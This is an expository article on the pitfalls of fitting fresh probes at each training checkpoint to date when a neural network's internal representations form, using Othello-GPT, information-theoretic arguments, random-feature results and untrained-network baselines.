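# Pitfalls of training fresh probes at every training checkpoint

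## How probes are used to date the formation of a representation

A neural network contains many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. When the network processes an input, it produces other numbers, called activations. Patterns in the activations often track facts about the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or which squares of a game board hold a piece. Such a pattern is called an internal representation. Researchers who study how networks learn want to know when in training a representation forms, so they can compare that with when the network's behaviour improves or when other representations form.

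A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one step of training. At step 0, the network is untrained and its weights are random. Some developers publish long series of checkpoints. The Pythia language models, on which much of this work relies, come with 154 each (Billa, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, 2026). Researchers can't see what a network represents by looking at its weights, so they train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a chosen property from the frozen network's activations. If the probe beats a stated baseline on held-out examples, the property is decodable by that type of probe. Researchers probe every checkpoint and plot the probes' performance against training step, and many papers date the representation's formation to the step at which the curve climbs. That date can be wrong, or it can mark when something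 else happened.

### Othello-GPT

A board game is a convenient example because the hidden facts are exact and anyone can compute them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next move in the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move (the four centre squares start full). After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

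The world state here, meaning the hidden situation that the sequence describes, is the board position. The move list doesn't show it directly, because a disc can change colour many times after a player places it. But a short program can compute the position from the moves, which gives the researcher a correct label for every square after every move.

Othello-GPT has eight layers. At each position in the move list it keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector:

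x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier moves, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already at the position. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for each possible move.

A probe takes one of these vectors x and outputs probabilities for the state of a square. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), which means it forms one weighted sum of the 512 numbers in x for each possible state, then converts the sums into probabilities. The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used adds a layer, computing softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With the labels black, white and empty, their linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence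 Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that a linear probe exceeded 99% accuracy when the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move.

These results describe a finished network. To date the board representation, one has to repeat the measurement on the checkpoints in between.

### The protocol

1. Choose a layer and a property with known labels, such as the state of each square.
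2. Load checkpoint t and freeze its weights, so that fitting the probe cannot alter the network.
3. Run a set of games through the network and store the residual-stream vectors at the chosen layer.
4. Fit a new probe, from scratch, on the vectors and labels from most of the games.
5. Score the probe on the games held out.
6. Discard the probe, load the next checkpoint and repeat with the same games.
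7. Plot accuracy against training step and read off an onset.

A fresh probe is trained from scratch at each checkpoint; some papers call it "refit" or "retrained". The protocol is widely used. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe, using logistic regression, at each of 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They kept prompts that shared a noun on the same side of the split so that the probe could not succeed by memorizing the noun. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted linear probes at all 16 layers of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and averaged over the layers. Billa probed the final layer of small transformers at 200 or more checkpoints per model, with only 200 examples per task, 80% of them used for fitting. Such choices affect the estimated date, since an average over layers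 can cross a threshold later than the best single layer does.

### Reading off an onset

The onset is the first checkpoint at which the score reaches a threshold and stays there. Write a(k) for the held-out accuracy at the k-th checkpoint and s(k) for its training step. For a threshold τ and a run length m,

onset(τ, m) = the smallest s(k) for which a(k), a(k+1), …, a(k+m−1) are all at least τ.

With m = 1 this is simply the first crossing. A larger m guards against a lucky reading. Here is an invented curve for a board probe:

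| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

And here are the onsets that it yields:

| Threshold τ | Onset with m = 1 | Onset with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
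| 0.90 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.95 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The same network and set of probes give six different dates. The first row is also a realistic case, since untrained networks pass many probes.

Published rules differ in this way. Reblitz-Richardson takes the first checkpoint with a mean accuracy of 0.70 (m = 1). Billa requires an accuracy of 0.5 at three consecutive checkpoints, but scores the network's own answers rather than a probe's. Billa's checkpoints are 100 steps apart at first, then 500, then 2,000, so the same rule requires stability over 200 steps early in training and 4,000 steps late in training.

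The problem is worse when the curve is shallow, because a little noise in accuracy then moves the threshold crossing a long way. One of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets pairs sentences that describe the same act but differ morally, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. Four random splits of these pairs into fitting and test data gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. The averaged curve levels off near 0.77, so a threshold of 0.80 would have given no onset.

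The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely probes can date a representation. A variable that first becomes readable at one checkpoint could have done so at any point since the previous one. If the probe already passes at the first checkpoint tested, the curve gives only a latest possible date. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, probed six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, the earliest at step 1,000. By then the probes for the target variable already scored at least 0.990 at every size, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These checkpoints therefore cannot show when before step 1,000 the variable became readable, or whether it did so at the same time in small and large models.

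### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a way of monitoring a network and compared them to thermometers placed at many points inside it. They probed a small network for handwritten digits at the beginning and end of training, and Inception v3, a large image classifier, at four moments during two weeks of training. They were mostly interested in how the layers differ. They liked linear probes partly because fitting one is a convex problem, so a poor score can't come from the fit getting stuck in a false optimum.

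*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), the first study of learning dynamics in language models, tried the protocol and abandoned it. Saphra and Lopez trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia text and fitted classifiers for parts of speech, semantic categories and topic at each pass through the data. The classifiers' scores hardly changed, although the network's predictions and internal states changed considerably. Saphra and Lopez suspected that such classifiers may simply memorise each word's usual label, and concluded that the classifiers were "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". They instead used SVCCA, a correlation measure, to compare the network's internal states with those of a second network trained to predict the labels.

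Later work on transformers returned to probes. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, followed the language model ALBERT through training and found that it learned to predict different parts of speech at different speeds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa and saved about 62 checkpoints for *Probing Across Time*, which gave the approach its name. With linear classifiers for linguistic labels, 97% of the overall improvement came within the first fifth of RoBERTa's training.

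Liu and colleagues also dated learning by the number of updates needed to reach 90, 95 or 97% of the best score in the whole run. On the invented curve above, 90% of the maximum is 0.873, which the probe first reaches at step 5,000. A relative threshold suits tasks with different maximum scores, but it always returns a date, even where the network learned nothing. In one of their tests, in which the model itself chose between words such as "always" and "never", RoBERTa scored best before any training, so the rule dates that skill to step 0.

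### Why fit a new probe each time

The numbers in a residual stream have no fixed meaning, because training can rotate a representation in activation space without destroying it. For example, the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" may be different at step 10,000 than at step 5,000.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) measured how much probes turn between checkpoints in *Subspace Chronicles*. They fitted 2,610 linear probes for nine language tasks to checkpoints from five training runs of the language model BERT. Each probe picks out a subspace of the activations, and the angle between two subspaces is 0 degrees if they are the same and 90 degrees if they have nothing in common. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, when the probes' scores rose fastest, the subspaces turned by around 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. Towards the end of training they still turned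 by 5 to 20 degrees, although the scores had nearly stopped changing.

A fixed probe, fitted once and applied unchanged to other checkpoints, can fail even when the representation is still there. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe lost about twice as much accuracy as a fresh one over further training. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint seems like the obvious fix.

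Training a fresh probe at every checkpoint weakens the comparison with a thermometer, which keeps its scale between readings, because each new probe learns its own scale from the correct labels. Each point on the curve shows how well a newly trained classifier can do with the activations at that step. That performance depends on the network, the classifier and the number of labelled examples used to train it.

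### Four claims from one curve

Suppose that the board curve for Othello-GPT climbs from 0.74 to 0.97. A reader might draw any of these conclusions from it:

1. The information is present: by some step, the activations suffice to reconstruct the board.
2. A simple reader can extract it: by some step, a linear probe, for instance, recovers the board from the activations.
3. Training built it: the network acquired a representation of the board around that step, which it did not have before.
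4. The model uses it: from around that step, the network's choice of moves depends on the board.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov found that researchers took good probe scores to show the quality of a representation, its readability, its extractability or even how the model does its task. They did not always distinguish between these claims, and they often left the terms undefined.

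The curve directly measures how well one type of probe, trained on a given amount of data, can extract the information. If the held-out score is clearly above chance, the information must be present in the activations, but dating its presence is not very useful. The moves determine the board, so any activations that preserve the moves also contain the board, whether or not the network has computed it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file, where the dump contains more information but only the picture would help a person escape in time.

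It is harder to establish that training built the representation. A rise in probe accuracy after step 0 shows that the activations changed in a way that makes the board easier to decode. But the activations might only encode the moves more clearly, and a strong enough probe could then compute the board from the moves and produce the same curve.

A probe's score does not show whether the network uses the representation, because the probe is trained separately and scored without reference to the network's output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version of Othello-GPT in which a linear probe could read the board, but the network's choice of moves did not depend on it. The network still made legal moves about 95% of the time. This differs from the standard account of Othello-GPT, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025)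 summarises it, in which the network first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it.

So the four claims can have four different dates, and the probe's date isn't necessarily the earliest. Li and colleagues' linear probes did only slightly better on the trained Othello-GPT than on an untrained one, although edits to the trained model's activations showed that its moves depended on its representation of the board. Someone running those probes at every checkpoint would have seen a nearly flat curve and concluded that the representation never formed.

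## Why an untrained network can already pass a probe

At step 0 a network has learned nothing, but it still computes activations from its input, and different inputs give different activations. A probe trained on labelled examples can therefore learn to predict some properties of the input from the activations. Its accuracy depends on how much information about the input the random weights preserve, and on how hard the property is to extract from that information.

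### The input already contains the answer

Let S be the input, such as a list of Othello moves, T the property to predict, such as the colour of the disc on square d5, and R = f(S) the activations that the network computes. The entropy H(T) measures the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

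By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on S can add information about T:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

This holds for every function f, so a trained network's activations, like a random network's, never contain more information about the board than the move list does.

A random network could still contain less, and training could then make up the loss. But a network loses information only if it maps different inputs to the same activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this practically never happens, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors to map them to. If every sentence has its own activations, some function g recovers the sentence from them, and applying the inequality twice gives

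I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; g(f(S))) = I(T; S)

so all of these quantities are equal. They made the argument about BERT, but nothing in it depends on BERT's training.

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that activations are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, two different prompts end in the same hidden state with probability zero, and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient steps. The proof relies on the hidden state being a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. The difference between two prompts' states is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, and it's easy to rule out the first case by constructing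 weights that separate the prompts. The theorem doesn't cover networks with ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an error, from the hidden states at a single layer of trained GPT-2 Small.

In Othello the moves determine the board, so H(T | S) = 0. If a random transformer gives every move list a different representation, H(T | R) is also 0 at step 0 and stays 0 throughout training, so a plot of the mutual information between T and R against training step would be a horizontal line. The information about the board comes from the input, so asking when it appeared during training is usually the wrong question.

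Some networks lose information, but training doesn't generally restore it. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used linear decoders to reconstruct the input of each layer of an image network from its output, once with the layer's trained weights and once with random ones. Averaged over layers, reconstruction was worse with the trained weights in 10 of 13 networks. The differences in R², the share of variance that the decoder recovers, were small, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039. Four were smaller than 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to interpret.

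Pimentel and colleagues concluded from their argument that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find. A probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), so a better probe gives a tighter estimate of the mutual information. This advice doesn't work for dating when a network learns something, because a perfect probe would score the maximum at every checkpoint. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that representations may differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, but they left the definition of ease to others.

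Their measurements show that it matters how easily a probe can extract information. They compared BERT's vectors with fastText embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. One can in principle work out the word from its BERT vector, so that vector can't contain less information about the part of speech than the fastText one. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes did no better on BERT than on fastText. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and fastText left 0.23. The probes had a limited number of examples to learn from, and the information was harder to extract from BERT's vectors.

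### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a reader with limited abilities. Let V be the family of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes the activations R and assigns a probability f[R](T) to the correct label. The remaining uncertainty for this reader is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

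H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

(Strictly, this is an infimum, since the best predictor may exist only as a limit.) H_V(T | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see no activations and know only how common each label is. The usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with noise of a fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target, so the R² of a linear probe measures it.

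Computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but nobody can use that information without the means to decrypt it. A simpler example has two random bits, a and b, and a label T that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Together the bits determine T, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear classifier on a and b can only give both labels a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If a later layer adds the product ab as a third number, then T = a + b − 2ab, and the usable information rises to 1 bit, even though the layer has added no information about T that wasn't already in a and b. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear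 encoding has high total information but low usable information.

At each checkpoint, the fresh probe therefore estimates how much information its family of predictors can use. This amount can change a great deal over training while the mutual information stays constant, and it can also go down. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on photographs from ten numbered classes to report only whether the class number was odd or even. Small decoder networks could at first extract more and more information about which of the ten classes an image belonged to, but around epoch 100 most of this gain began to disappear, a decline that reporting only the onset would leave out.

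The estimate also depends on how many labelled examples the probe gets. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that, for typical families, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is larger for more complex families. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) includes the number of examples in the definition, as the information a learner can extract after seeing N examples. This quantity starts at zero and approaches usable information as N grows, but it can be negative in between. With very few examples, learners that used BERT's vectors overfitted and predicted worse than a simple tally of the labels.

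### Adding up sixty moves

A random network can make some properties easy to extract just by adding things up. Othello has 60 possible moves, and an untrained network assigns each one a random vector, its embedding. Take 60 random vectors e₁, …, e₆₀ of length 1 in 512 dimensions, the width of Othello-GPT, and suppose that the network only sums the embeddings of the moves so far:

x = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + s₆₀e₆₀

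where sⱼ is 1 if a player has moved on square j and 0 otherwise. This isn't far from what an untrained attention layer does. With small random weights, it pays nearly equal attention to all earlier positions, so it averages a random transformation of their embeddings.

To find out whether someone has played square j, the simplest method is to take the dot product of x with eⱼ:

eⱼ · x = sⱼ + (the sum of eⱼ · eᵢ over all other squares i that players have used)

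The signal is 1 or 0. Each other square in use adds only a little noise, because two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their dot product averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. If all 59 other squares are in use, the total noise has a standard deviation of √(59/512), or about 0.34, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time. With 30 other squares in use, the standard deviation is about 0.24 and the error rate is 2%.

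A fitted linear probe can remove all the noise. Sixty random vectors in 512 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so none is a weighted sum of the others. Each square j therefore has a weight vector wⱼ with wⱼ · eⱼ = 1 and wⱼ · eᵢ = 0 for every other square i, which gives wⱼ · x = sⱼ exactly. Because x always lies in the 60-dimensional space the embeddings span, 60 sufficiently varied positions are enough to learn the weights.

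Even before any training, a linear probe can therefore detect whether a square has been played. Discs never leave an Othello board, so this also determines whether the square is empty, one of the three labels in the usual board probe.

The colours of the discs are a different matter. Consider two openings that use the same four moves:

- f5 f4 c3 d6
- f5 d6 c3 f4

The two games have the same sum x but end with different boards. In the first game, White's move to f4 traps the black disc on e4 against the white disc on d4 and flips it. Black's c3 then turns d4 black, so White's later move to d6 has no white disc to trap d5 against, and d5 stays black. In the second game, White plays d6 first and flips d5, but can no longer flip e4 by the time it plays f4. The games therefore end with the colours of d5 and e4 swapped. No probe of any kind could distinguish the two boards using x, because the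 sum doesn't preserve the order of the moves.

A real transformer also receives the position of each move in the list. Adding a position vector to each embedding wouldn't help, because the position vectors add up to the same total in both games. A random nonlinear layer before the sum would help, because it gives each combination of move and time its own vector. But there are 3,600 combinations and only 512 dimensions, so the noise returns.

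Even with a noise-free reading of every move and its time, a linear probe could not work out the colours, because it adds up a separate contribution from each move and the effect of one move depends on the others. White's d6 leaves d5 black in f5 f4 c3 d6, but flips it in f5 f4 e3 d6 because Black's e3 leaves d4 white. A fixed weight on c3 or e3 would correct for this in some games and not in others. Working out the colours requires computing interactions between moves, like the product ab above, repeatedly as the game goes on.

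This is a problem for definitions of when a representation forms. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a property is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it to within a stated tolerance, for a given model, location in the model and distribution of inputs. The survey calls this "representation formation" and distinguishes it from the model's use of the representation. By this definition, the untrained network already represents which squares players have used, even though training did not form that representation.

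### Random features

With enough random nonlinear units, a linear probe can read much more than sums of the inputs. Each unit computes a random function of the input, and the probe can combine these functions into the one it is trained to predict. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state this as a proposition in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. The proposition follows from earlier work on random features.

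Let z₁(x), …, z_k(x) be the hidden properties of an input x, which they call latents, and let ψ_ω(x) be the output of a unit with random weights ω. Suppose that no unit's output is larger than K in absolute value and that each latent is a weighted average over all possible units:

zⱼ(x) = E_ω[βⱼ(ω) ψ_ω(x)], with E_ω[βⱼ(ω)²] ≤ R²

R here is a number that limits how large the weights β need to be. Now draw d units at random and let f(x) be the vector of their outputs, scaled by 1/√d. If

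d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a matrix W for which

E_x ‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

A linear readout can recover the latents from a random layer to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. The proof estimates the average over all possible units from a sample of d units, as an opinion poll does with people. The expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d.

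The width the formula gives depends heavily on R. For two latents with K = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 3,600 units when R = 3 and 360,000 when R = 30. These widths are sufficient but often far more than necessary. A latent tends to need a small R if it varies smoothly with the input and a large R if it changes abruptly. The colour of an Othello disc late in a game presumably needs a large R, because it can depend on the order of two early moves.

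Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation. They drew two latents at random from a square and turned them into 256 inputs of the form cos(w · z + b), with random w and b. They fed these inputs to a two-layer ReLU network and varied its width from 4 to 1,024. They fitted linear probes on 8,000 examples and tested them on 2,000 others. On the untrained network, the probe's R² rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 at a width of about 100. Beyond that width, R² could no longer be used to tell the untrained network from one trained to output the latents.

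The simulation makes it easier than usual for an untrained network to pass a probe. The inputs are already 256 random features of only two latents, so a linear probe could probably read the latents directly from the inputs, and the network mainly has to preserve that information. An untrained network has much less of this advantage when its inputs are pixels or lists of moves.

### Looking at the rest of the activations

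The two networks in the simulation get the same probe score, but their activations are very different. The trained network's activations are close to a flat, stretched copy of the latent square. In the untrained network, the latents account for a small part of the activity, and most of the rest is curvature that the probe doesn't use. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these cases apart.

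Reverse predictivity turns the probe around. One fits a linear map from the latents to the activations and asks what share of the activations' total variance it explains:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error of the predicted activations) / (total variance of the activations)

If 2 of 512 coordinates are the latents and the other 510 are unrelated to them, all with the same variance, an ordinary probe has an R² of 1, while the reverse R² is 2/512, or 0.004. In the simulation, the reverse R² of the untrained network levelled off near 0.2. This is about what one would expect, since a linear map of the latents explains 25% of the variance of the inputs. The trained network reached a reverse R² of 0.99 at a width of 1,024, but only when training included a strong penalty on large weights. Without the penalty it reached 0.78. The ordinary probe scored perfectly in both cases.

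To measure spectral concentration, one finds the directions in which the activations vary most, keeps as many as there are independent latents, and rescales them to equal variance. The score is the average share of each direction's variance that a linear function of the latents explains. This test worked less well in wide networks, because the untrained network's score rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024.

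The last test is whether a probe still works on inputs unlike those it was fitted on. In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on latents near the centre of the square and tested them on latents further out. Untrained networks did clearly worse than trained ones at small and moderate widths, but nearly matched them at large widths.

A low score on these tests means only that the chosen latents don't dominate the representation. A network may faithfully encode the days of the week on a circle, for instance, and still get a low reverse R², because a circle is not a linear function of the day's number. A useful representation may also account for very little of the variance. Among three sizes of the vision model DINOv3, the largest had a higher ordinary R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257). A reverse R² that falls during training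 could therefore mean that the network is also learning about other things.

The reverse R² isn't always low at step 0 either. On two standard sets of computer-generated images, pretrained encoders decoded the latents better than untrained ones but had a lower reverse R². The untrained encoders' activations varied along only a few directions, so a few latents could explain a large share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the reverse R² with its ceiling, the share of activation variance in the leading r directions, where r is the number of independent latents. These results don't show whether a network uses the latents, and they cover only untrained and finished networks, not the checkpoints in between.

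### Real widths and sample sizes

The theory explains why an untrained network can pass a probe, but it doesn't predict the score. Two prompts never share a hidden state, but their states can still be so close together that no practical probe could separate them. The random-features bound depends on R, which nobody knows for the board of an Othello game or the grammar of a sentence. It also assumes independently drawn units, but the units in a deep transformer share the outputs of earlier layers. Kutluozen and colleagues found that an untrained DINOv3 with a width of 768 was still well short of the pretrained one, unlike in the simulation.

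The proposition also guarantees only that good weights W exist. They still have to be learned from examples, which can take a lot of examples if the useful signal is spread thinly over many random units. The score also depends on the probe's settings. The untrained DINOv3 had an average R² of 0.33 when the penalty on large weights was fixed in advance, and 0.66 when the penalty was tuned on the data.

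This can change an onset without any change in the network. Billa fitted probes on 160 examples per task. With 100 times as many, the same type of probe might pass the threshold at an earlier checkpoint, or at step 0. The untrained network's score therefore needs to be measured, using the same architecture, probe and number of examples as the rest of the curve.

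## Baselines from untrained networks and from the input alone

Researchers interpret a probe's score by comparing it with the score of a similar probe trained where the computation in question is absent. They can train this baseline probe on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture, or directly on a simple description of the input, such as a count of its words. The two baselines can differ a lot, and so can the checkpoints at which the network appears to have learned the computation.

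### Random encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared how much different training tasks teach a network about syntax. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on language modelling, translation and two other tasks, and used an LSTM with random weights as a baseline. They then trained small nonlinear classifiers on the hidden states to predict each word's part of speech (45 possible tags) and its supertag, a finer label (1,327 possible tags) that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. With classifiers trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags.

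When the classifiers had only 1% of the sentences to learn from, the best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained LSTM fell below every trained model, and even below a rule that ignores context and gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the classifiers memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained classifiers to predict a nearby word from a hidden state. These classifiers did better with the untrained LSTM's hidden states than with those of any trained model.

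The number of labelled examples can change the start of a probe curve much more than the end. With 50,000 sentences, a supertag curve would rise by about 8 points over training. With 500, the curve for the same training run would start far lower and rise much further.

In *No Training Required* (2019), Wieting and Kiela built sentence encoders with random weights on top of pretrained word vectors, and found that trained encoders did surprisingly little better. The word vectors already held a lot of information from their training on text, so the comparison shows only how little the encoders' training added. Anyone who builds a random baseline has to choose which parts of the network to randomise.

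### A hundred untrained networks

A training run has only one step 0, and its score may be high or low by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test that uses many untrained networks instead. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.)

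For a probe, the test works as follows. Fit the probe to the trained network and call its accuracy T. Reinitialise the network's weights at random B times, fit the same type of probe each time, and call the accuracies T₁, …, T_B. Then

p = (1 + the number of untrained networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

The added 1s keep the rate of false positives at or below the stated level for any B. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

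The paper applies this to three probing tasks. In the first, linear probes used BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the pretrained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 reinitialised copies. The advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so more sentences might have shown a significant difference.

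The second task was part-of-speech tagging, with 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers did significantly better than the untrained networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word, which random layers preserve.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on the places' names. This time, the 100 comparison networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and with random blocks this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. The difference was about 25 standard deviations in the final layers, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with what the embeddings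 already provide.

The choice of random network could change the training step at which a layer first beats the baseline. Suppose that a model's embeddings come to reflect geography by step 500, and its later layers improve on them only after step 50,000. The last layer would beat fully random networks at step 500, but it would not beat networks that share the model's current embeddings and are otherwise random until after step 50,000.

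Testing a whole training run requires fitting probes to the fully random networks only once, because the same 100 scores serve for every checkpoint. At the 5% level, a checkpoint passes if it scores above the fifth-highest untrained score. But the 37 checkpoints and 16 layers in Reblitz-Richardson's study make 592 probes, of which about 29 would pass by chance if the network had learned nothing. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would require almost 12,000 untrained networks before any probe could pass. Requiring several passes in a row takes less computation, but it helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar networks and tend to pass or fail together.

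### Measuring gains from step 0

He and colleagues fitted a probe at step 0 for each of their tasks. Here are some of the results for Pythia-6.9B, where chance is 0.5:

| Task | Step 0 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement: "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement: "The judge by the street" | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement: "The author that admires the senators" | 0.73 | 1.00 |
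| Which of two named people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Whether "84 is greater than 64" is true | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The final scores are almost identical, but only some of these tasks leave much room for training to make a difference.

The untrained network has not learned to compare numbers, but a probe can do the comparison itself. If the activations show which number came first and which came second, a linear probe can learn a value for each number and subtract the second value from the first. The sign of the result shows which number is greater. The task used 1,000 pairs of numbers from 2 to 99, so each number appears in about 20 pairs. He and colleagues kept both orders of a pair together in either the fitting data or the test data, but individual numbers still appeared in both. They accept that these scores do not show that the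 model encodes the comparison.

If the probe had been tested only on numbers absent from its training set, the step-0 score would probably have fallen to chance. The embedding of 73 is random at step 0, so a probe trained without labeled examples of 73 can't use it to predict the number's size.

A single step-0 score is also noisy. The 0.43 in the table is below chance, and He and colleagues could not determine why. The smaller Pythia-1B scored 0.53 on the same task. On the sentences about authors and senators, the untrained 1B model scored 0.56 and the untrained 6.9B model scored 0.73.

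He and colleagues also used the step-0 score in a rule for dating onsets. Under this rule, a category becomes decodable at the first of three successive checkpoints where the accuracy is at least

max(0.55, step-0 accuracy + 0.05)

The probes took as input the rows of the readout, the output matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores. Each token has one row, from which the probes predicted whether the token belonged to a category such as nouns for animals. The 35 categories came from the lexical database WordNet. In Pythia-160M, all of them became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000, with a median onset at step 256.

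This rule ignores what a probe could predict from simpler facts about the tokens. When He and colleagues gave a probe only each token's frequency, length and a few similar features, it predicted some categories well early in training. The median accuracy from the readout rows stayed above this baseline only from step 512 onward, one checkpoint later than the median onset. Another category, nouns for relations, had passed only because variants of the same word, differing in capitalization for example, fell on both sides of the split. When the variants were kept together, its accuracy stayed at 0.5 throughout training.

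The fixed margin of 0.05 causes two problems. A property that starts at an accuracy of 0.96 would need to reach 1.01, so it could never have an onset. In addition, a category with only 20 tokens leaves about seven for the test set. One more correct answer among those seven raises the balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for members and non-members, by 0.07, more than the margin.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

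Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, takes the baseline from the input and adds an upper limit. Let T be the quantity to predict, I the full input, and O a restricted part or simple description of it. Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains for someone who knows O. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the highest that any could reach from the full input. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

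normalised score = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

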